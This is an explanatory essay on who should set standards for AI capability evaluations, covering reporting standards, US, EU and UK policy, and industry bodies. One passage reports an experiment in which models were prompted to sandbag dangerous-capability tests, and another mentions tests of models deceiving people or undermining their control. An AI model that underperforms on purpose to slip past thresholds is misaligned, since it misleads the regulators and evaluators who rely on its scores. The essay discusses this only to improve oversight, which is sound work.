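Leading developers' safety policies depend partly on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which the company tracks capabilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm and works out how that harm might happen. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release.

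A high score on such a test shows at least that the model can do the tasks in it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluator wrote a poor prompt, set too small a budget, or left on safeguards that an attacker could get around. A developer loses some publicity from a disappointing mathematics score, so it has a good reason to try again. But a low score for bioweapons knowledge lets it release its model sooner and with fewer safeguards, so it has little commercial reason to look for a mistake. An attacker may then be the first to find the mistake, and if the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back. An exaggerated score also does harm, because it leads to safeguards that get in the way of legitimate researchers, but the developer can relax those later.

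McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that evaluations could underestimate models' cybersecurity capabilities. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The evaluators told the models whether each attempt had worked, which is fairly realistic, since a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that established evaluation methods cannot give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks.

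To judge how much a low score means, readers need to know how the developer got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat behind each test, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, results, comparison with human experts or another baseline, and interpretation. On elicitation, it asks for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the prompts, tools and scaffold, and the limits on computing power. If publishing some of these details would help an attacker, the developer can instead show them privately to an independent body that vouches for them.

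STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and whether they set those thresholds before running the test. In one of its invented examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. In another, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A developer using a 60% threshold would clear this model in the first set-up but not in the second.

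*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as human and automated grading. It scores each criterion on the best treatment of any test in any report. On that basis, developers fully met eight criteria, partly met eight, and did not meet seven at all. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

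Reporting on individual tests was patchier. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved somewhat but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and Gemini turned out to be ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had faced a harder format.)

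OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on that virology test, in a format where the model picks one right answer. The test's creators at SecureBio later ran both models in the format they recommend, where the model must find every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden progress in a dangerous field. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

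These findings cover three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. All three reviewers had also helped to write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test.

### Laws that rely on the scores

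Governments have also begun to rely on benchmark results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites several provisions of the EU's AI Act under which benchmarks are supposed to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

If a law sets a threshold score, a few points can decide whether a rule applies, and a developer may have a reason to aim for a low score. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. This is called sandbagging, and a regulator that looks only for inflated scores, the usual worry about launch announcements, would miss it.

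Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own names, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. They conclude that quantitative benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances policymakers want. They deliberately gathered works that criticise benchmarks, so the review cannot show how common each fault is. But one study they cite found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results.

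As a remedy, they want a standard way of judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a particular use. This would help a regulator choose among existing tests without making every developer run the same ones. They think a standard set of metrics may be unnecessary.

### Which models a country should fund

Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, mainly asked what public benchmark results could reveal about India's models. The government's IndiaAI Mission supports 12 organisations building models. By August 2026, ten of them had published no scores in any of the eight fields surveyed. In four of those fields, including cybersecurity and scientific research, no Indian model in the survey had a score.

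A missing score can mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it but kept the result private, or left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test doesn't suit the model. Agarwal and Jain could not tell from the public record which explanation applied. A ministry could therefore stop funding a good model if it treats missing scores as failures, or keep funding a bad one if it ignores them.

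Even Sarvam AI, the Indian developer that publishes the most results, gets its best scores on tests that the leaders no longer report. Its Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500, but none of the four leading models had a published score on either. Three benchmarks allowed a comparison between the best leading model, the best smaller foreign model and the best Indian model. One of them, BrowseComp, tests how well a model finds information on the web.

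| Benchmark | Leading models | Mid-sized foreign models | Indian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 46.0% | 11.2% |
| BrowseComp | 91.2% | 77.1% | 49.5% |

Different settings might explain much of the 8.5-point gap between the second and third columns on GPQA Diamond, since Anthropic and Epoch AI once got results ten points apart for the same model on that test. Settings probably can't explain the gap on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues found that models gained about 25 points there when they could keep resubmitting and the evaluators told them whether each answer was right. With another 25 points, Sarvam-105B would still be almost ten points behind Inkling, the mid-sized model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. But Inkling has about 41 billion parameters active at a time and Sarvam-105B about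 10 billion, so the gap is not good evidence that Sarvam's engineers are less skilled.

Agarwal and Jain suggest requiring developers who receive substantial public computing support to report scores on a specified set of benchmarks, disclose their evaluation settings and accept some independent testing. A government could impose these requirements without waiting for an international standard, at least for comparing the models it pays for.

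### Which model a buyer should choose

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them for *More than Marketing?*. Academics mostly accepted a higher score as progress. People who worked on products or policy also used scores to compare models, but rarely thought a score was enough for an important decision. A low score was more likely to get a model rejected than a high score was to get one accepted. One engineer compared benchmarks to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people.

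Many of the interviewees wrote tests for their own tasks or checked the model's work by hand. One asked whether a firm should rely on models that score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark or wait until they score closer to 95% or 99%. The answer depends on how much a mistake would harm the firm, which no public benchmark can measure. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in September 2024, before agents became common, so they are best read as a record of how buyers thought then.

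More recent results also suggest that buyers should test models on their own tasks. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model it considered. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, but across all seven its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A company could choose the model that is cheaper on most benchmarks and still pay more for its own tasks.

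Scores that allow several answers per task can also mislead buyers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, but a customer who doesn't know the answer may be unable to pick out the right one. In runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

A company with one task to automate can avoid most of these problems by running a few models on its own past cases, with the tools and budget it would use in practice. It needs public benchmarks only to decide which models to try, and rough figures are good enough for that.

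## The case for government setting the standard

A company choosing a model can test a few candidates on its own work, but it can't easily find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and it has little reason to publish its findings for other buyers. Supporters of a government standard want the state to fill these gaps. They argue that it can pay for measurements that everyone uses, force developers to disclose how they got their scores, test for threats that its own agencies know about, and answer to voters for the decisions that follow.

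### What the state can offer

A reliable, published comparison of AI models is close to what economists call a public good, something people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. If a firm spent a million dollars on careful tests, its rivals could read the results for free, so firms will probably test less than buyers as a group would like. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, describe NIST's work as improving measurements that American companies and consumers rely on. The UK government gives a similar reason for publishing its own test results, which its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls a shared evidence base. This argument supports public funding more than public control, since a ministry could pay a university to do the testing.

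Government's power to compel disclosure is harder to replace. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only 12 companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Details of testing are even scarcer. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they reviewed fully described elicitation. A government could require every developer by law to provide this information and fine those that refused.

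To test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone attack a power station, an evaluator also needs to know which weaknesses attackers look for and which steps they find hard. Defence and intelligence agencies know some of this but can't publish it. NIST's testing centre can develop its methods with those agencies, while a university or a company would need their permission to see the same information.

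The democratic argument for government concerns the decisions made after a model is tested. Two experts can agree that a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting but disagree about whether the company should release it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It listed ten gaps in British law, including no defined risk thresholds, no powers to obtain models for testing, and no independent checks on companies' safety claims.

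All four arguments apply to benchmarks for bioweapons or hacking, but they are much weaker for some other benchmarks. Writing a mathematics test requires no secret intelligence, and voters have no obvious stake in how many trials a developer runs on AIME. A government could therefore have a good claim to set thresholds and disclosure rules for dangerous capabilities, but not much of a claim to choose the programming tests in a launch announcement.

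### Taylor's proposal for public tests

The physicist Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre at NIST in 2023, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them. He proposes that the centre publish a set of standardised public testing tools to complement the government's classified tests.

Taylor compares AI testing to making computer chips. A manufacturer that tests a chip only at the end of production learns that the chip has failed, but not why. If it measures after each step, it learns which step went wrong while there is still time to fix the problem. Taylor says most testing of advanced AI happens at the end of development, although developers ship a new product about every six months. He wants government engineers to work inside and alongside the AI companies, testing models during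 development.

Taylor thinks the government got this wrong in 2023 because its own evaluators had neither the money nor the access to work closely with developers. A consortium of more than 200 organisations did work well, spreading shared practices on child safety, biodefence and ways of marking AI-generated material. Taylor would start the public tests in the three fields where the consortium already has working groups, and he asks Congress to pay for the engineers.

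To get companies to use the tests, Taylor would start with federal purchasing. An agency could require each AI system it buys to come with evidence from the public tests, covering what the tester checked, how, and with what margin of error. His precedent is FIPS 140, a US standard for the hardware and software that encrypt data. NIST has run the validation programme since 1995, and Taylor credits it with building the market for trustworthy encryption products. Private laboratories do the programme's testing, so a government can set and enforce a standard without running every test itself.

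Publishing a test might show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. But a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Publishing a benchmark's questions, by contrast, can contaminate models' training data, and a detailed test of bioweapons knowledge could itself help an attacker. A government could publish its methods and keep the questions private, but outsiders could then check only part of the work.

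Taylor also points to mathematics, where anyone can download a computer-checkable proof from an AI system and verify it in minutes. He wants similar formal checks in engineering, biotechnology and defence, but admits those fields are lagging. Creating such checks is probably the hardest part of his plan, because a computer can check that a proof follows from its assumptions, but whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory depends on the novice and the laboratory.

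Taylor may also have a commercial interest, since he now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and is asking the government to favour products that come with formal verification. His admission that his own team was in the wrong place and lacked access is more persuasive because it does not obviously benefit him.

Taylor's plan would create a test standard for a few fields and a reporting standard for companies that sell to the government. A developer with no federal customers could ignore both.

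### The American testing centre

The centre Taylor set up began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It changed its name again after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which introduced "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI. Other agencies are changing their wording too, and NASA's introduction to AI is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated).

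The centre is now called CAISSI, and its NIST home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary testing agreements with them, and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

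Most of the centre's guidance, including the January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, sets out protocol and reporting, and none of it is compulsory. In November the centre published a companion draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies that measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The draft is open for public comment for 90 days. NIST comes closer to a test standard with the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme it launched in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. The centre has also agreed to support testing for USAi, a federal government AI service, so part of Taylor's purchasing idea is already under way.

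Critics of a government standard worry that politicians will control what it measures, and the centre's remit gives them some evidence. The remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. NIST's list of the centre's recent work includes five assessments of named developers' models published since June 2025, all of Chinese models. These assessments do little to help readers compare American models with each other, though they may be accurate, and the centre may well test American models privately under its agreements.

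The centre's two name changes in 16 months also suggest that its priorities depend on who is in office. Supporters of a government standard can reply that democratic control is supposed to work this way, but it is a drawback for measurement, because a series of scores is useful only if the evaluator tests the same thing for years. A fixed budget and a director who can't be dismissed for an unwelcome result would help, and some countries already protect their statistical offices this way.

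### A secret benchmark with a threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the clearest American example of a government test standard. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

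The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to the model before its release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

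The order therefore sets the test, and presumably the protocol, but requires no public disclosure. Secrecy prevents contamination and keeps the questions away from attackers, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders learned how much the harness mattered on ARC-AGI-3 only because OpenAI and ARC Prize argued about it in public. A similar fault in a classified harness could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside the agencies noticing.

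The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that the NSA director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent checks the result. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The NSA would still make the final decision. This seems sensible, although the centres depend on the Defense Department and the extra step would take time.

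### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has taken a different approach to companies' internal safety work. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

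The accord covers how companies manage risk, so it doesn't appear to specify which tests to run, how to run them or what to disclose. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure without checking whether a rival used the same one. The January standards could go further if they cover evaluations.

The obvious objection is that compliance is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the phrase "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Voluntary promises can still have some effect. Outsiders can see whether each company has hired an auditor by the deadline, and the accord leaves room for later legislation. But after the Seoul summit, many companies kept their promise and several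 did not, and the companies that break a promise are often the ones that most need to be held to a standard.

The administration may also leave companies to write the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security.

### Proposals in Congress

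Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The main differences are in how much the government would decide for itself:

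- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave the content of a standard largely open.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. The regulator would need some rule for deciding which results were good enough, and that rule could become a test standard.
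- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is close to what Taylor wants and would give the government the most direct control over protocol.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences, the government would have no simple way to exclude an evaluator that is careless or too close to its client. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic says it will rewrite that part.

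A high legal bar protects companies from an official who misreads a benchmark, which is a reasonable concern given how much test settings can change a score. But it also means that a worrying result would rarely be enough to delay a release, because a score measures what a model can do in a test, and a government lawyer would still have to show a court that a catastrophe was close.

Legislation is also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, so a test that Congress wrote into the law could be out of date before anyone used it. Supporters can avoid much of this problem by putting the duty to test in the law and letting a regulator choose and replace the benchmarks. That gives the regulator more power, so political control over it matters more.

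### Disclosure in California

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, lets developers choose their own tests. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

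*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why California lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, and lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure lets government bodies check companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what they learn. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

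This is a reporting standard with legal force. It deals well with the complaint about slowness, because a company can switch to a better test without waiting for a new law. But it does much less to make results comparable. Suppose one developer tests for biological risk with multiple-choice questions and another with a laboratory trial, and both report that the risk is low. Both could comply with the law, and a reader still couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. The published summaries also needn't contain the details of prompts, budgets and scaffolds specified in STREAM.

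### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further and covers evaluation protocol. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document attempts to make them misbehave. The European Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

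The Act doesn't define the standardised protocols. Europe's formal standards bodies are supposed to supply standards eventually, and until then developers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance another way.

Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities, as the International Network's guide notes. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as a harness that deletes the model's notes. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get a similar answer. These requirements set a minimum quality for protocols without prescribing a particular protocol, so two companies could use different scaffolds and budgets and both satisfy the code.

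The documents mostly go to the regulator, not the public. An official in Brussels may therefore be able to compare two developers' methods, while a buyer still sees only the scores the developers announce.

### Best practice in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023, but it cannot require developers to provide them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It plans to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal technical standards.

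AISI already influences testing protocol by giving away Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and a library of ready-made tests. Each test comes with a prompt and scoring rule, which evaluators use by default. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. A standard can spread this way without a law because using it saves work. AISI's blog also lists published tests of particular models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so readers can see how it tests American models as well as Chinese ones.

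The Commons committee thinks voluntary cooperation is too weak a basis for this work. Such cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had already reported in September that AISI might not get to test the two companies' latest models.

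Ministers disagree with the committee. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law. A developer that found British tests too expensive could launch elsewhere. The EU has accepted a similar risk, but its market is much larger and companies are less willing to give it up. Reynolds's argument is therefore a reason for a mid-sized country to act with others. It has less force against an American law, because the US government has direct authority over most of the leading developers.

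### An international guide, and rival standards

If every government set its own standard, a developer might have to run a dozen sets of tests, and buyers still couldn't compare scores across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists partly to prevent this. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes how it later changed its name and shifted its focus from safety to measurement. Governments can agree on measurement methods, such as how to calculate a margin of error, even when they disagree about regulation.

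The Network's first guide, from July 2026, is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its advice follows the order of the work:

- Before choosing a benchmark, evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure. They should then read some of the questions and check that the test isn't saturated or contaminated.
- They should run several trials per question and choose a way of combining them that suits the purpose, such as the average for typical performance or the worst case for a risk assessment.
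- If another AI model grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a sample.
- They should record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs, not just the final score.
- They should report the uncertainty, and read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, refused, or seemed to know that it was in a test.

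An evaluator who followed this advice would avoid many of the problems with hosts, blocked questions and missing settings that make published scores hard to compare. The guide also suggests checking early results against the developer's scores, since a large difference may mean the host is running a faulty copy of the model.

These recommendations all concern protocol and record-keeping. The guide doesn't require any particular benchmark or cover how to interpret results. It advises evaluators to document a great deal, but sets no fixed list of what they must publish. Canada's institute discusses what to publish in a separate post. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that post as a case for maximum transparency, except for details that would help an attacker or contaminate a test.

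The guide came out 20 months after the Network was founded, and it mostly leaves out agents, referring readers to other documents for scaffolds and the isolated computers in which agents run. Settings now matter most for agents. AISI says the next guides will focus particularly on them, but so far evaluators have had to work without such a guide.

The Network also can't stop its members from competing. The United States is a member, but it has told its own centre to secure American dominance of international standards. China, whose models that centre has been assessing, is not a member. Even members that follow the guide closely could rank the same models differently, because the guide lets them choose their own prompts and settings.

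## The case for industry setting the standard

Governments can force developers to test their models, but they have been slow to decide how the testing should be done. People who want industry to set the standard argue that developers could do it faster and better, since they built the models and already test them every day.

### What developers know and can pay for

A developer can test a model months before release, search the training data for test questions, read all of the model's reasoning, and try as many prompts as it likes. Outside evaluators can do little of this. Epoch AI could only guess why its GPQA Diamond score for a Claude model differed from Anthropic's, but Anthropic's engineers could presumably have found the reason by comparing the two set-ups.

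Even people who distrust industry control accept part of this argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, calls talent the scarcest resource for a testing body and notes expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

Developers can also change a test quickly. If a company's engineers find a fault in a test harness, they can fix it the same day, while NIST takes public comments on a draft for 90 days before starting the final version. Developers can pay for testing, too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a new American body to test the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because it would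 need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power.

Supporters also point out that many technical standards began as voluntary agreements between producers, such as the first USB standard, which seven computer and telecoms companies developed in the 1990s. But those companies had a commercial reason to agree, since a product whose plug fits nobody else's socket loses sales at once. An AI developer loses nothing obvious when its scores can't be compared with a rival's, and may even benefit. A better precedent is MLCommons, through which makers of AI hardware have agreed on how to measure their own products.

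### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* came out on 21 September 2026, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. It calls on the United States to lead other countries in developing common technical standards for the most advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, OpenAI suggests three subjects for them:

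- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors, and how much research already happens autonomously inside an AI company
- how humans should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that this should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world.

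Measuring how much of a company's research AI does shows why developers have a strong claim to be involved in setting the standard. Suppose two companies each announce that AI does 80% of their research, but one counted lines of code and the other counted experiments that ran without human help. The two figures measure different things, and only the companies have the records that would show this.

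OpenAI proposes setting standards through CAISI (now CAISSI) together with national industry bodies, building on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Kenya. It also wants the process to consult academics, independent experts, and developers of both open and closed models. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. OpenAI compares this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

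Industry's plan would give the US government a large role. The government would bring the countries together and host the work, and OpenAI wants it to do some of the testing too. OpenAI's public policy agenda asks for a federal law that requires CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and build up a field of independent assessors. In exchange, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

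Two weeks earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. Meanwhile, he wrote, OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", to complement the law.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, found that OpenAI's earlier framework for federal law specified how it would override state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the framework depends. The September proposal partly fills that gap by listing what to measure. But its three subjects all concern safety, so they would be of little help to a buyer comparing two programming scores in a launch table.

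### A body run by the developers

OpenAI is also working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July 2026 proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would fund the body but its board should include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would write assessment protocols and choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous biological, cyber and "deception" capabilities. Hassabis says in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that formal rules could follow quickly once the tests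 had proved "effective and robust".

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to set up a standards body without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

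According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, the planners still disagreed about testing. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests to the ones it already runs. The planners had not settled whether the new body should run tests itself, or how to divide the work with CAISI if it did. This matters a great deal for comparability, because a body that only publishes standards leaves each company to run its own tests, and developers have already run SWE-bench Verified, an agreed test, in many different ways.

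### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has an organisation for this kind of work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and one of its three stated tasks is to support the development of standards.

The Frontier Model Forum's main work on testing concerns "frontier capability assessments", which are meant to find out whether a model could increase the risk of very serious harm. The Forum says they usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it. An assessment begins with threat modelling, in which the developer and outside specialists work out who might cause harm and how. The developer then chooses tests to suit the threat, and a separate assessment checks whether the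 developer's safeguards are good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum has given its members a common vocabulary and order of work, but not a common protocol. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) accepts that developers use "distinct assessment methodologies", depending on their resources, how capable they expect the model to be, and how they plan to release it. The report describes practice across the field, not any one company's method, so readers can't use it to check whether a particular developer did what its rivals do.

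The later reports leave developers similar room for choice. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings and add independence, but members use them "where appropriate". The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, a better record than that of the companies that made promises in Seoul. However, each member still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

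### How MLCommons made hardware scores comparable

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware. Before MLPerf began in 2018, a chip maker could time its product on whatever model and settings suited it, much as AI developers do when they report benchmark scores at a model's launch.

MLPerf's training benchmarks measure how long each entrant takes to train a specified model to a set level of quality. Because training times vary by chance, entrants repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest. If five runs took 20, 21, 22, 23 and 30 minutes, the result would be 22 minutes. A company therefore can't win by publishing its luckiest run or by stopping before the model reaches the required quality.

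Entrants choose between two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses an equivalent model and follows strict rules, so differences in results come from the hardware and the software that drives it. The open division allows other models and methods, so companies can demonstrate new techniques there, but readers know not to compare those results with ones from the closed division.

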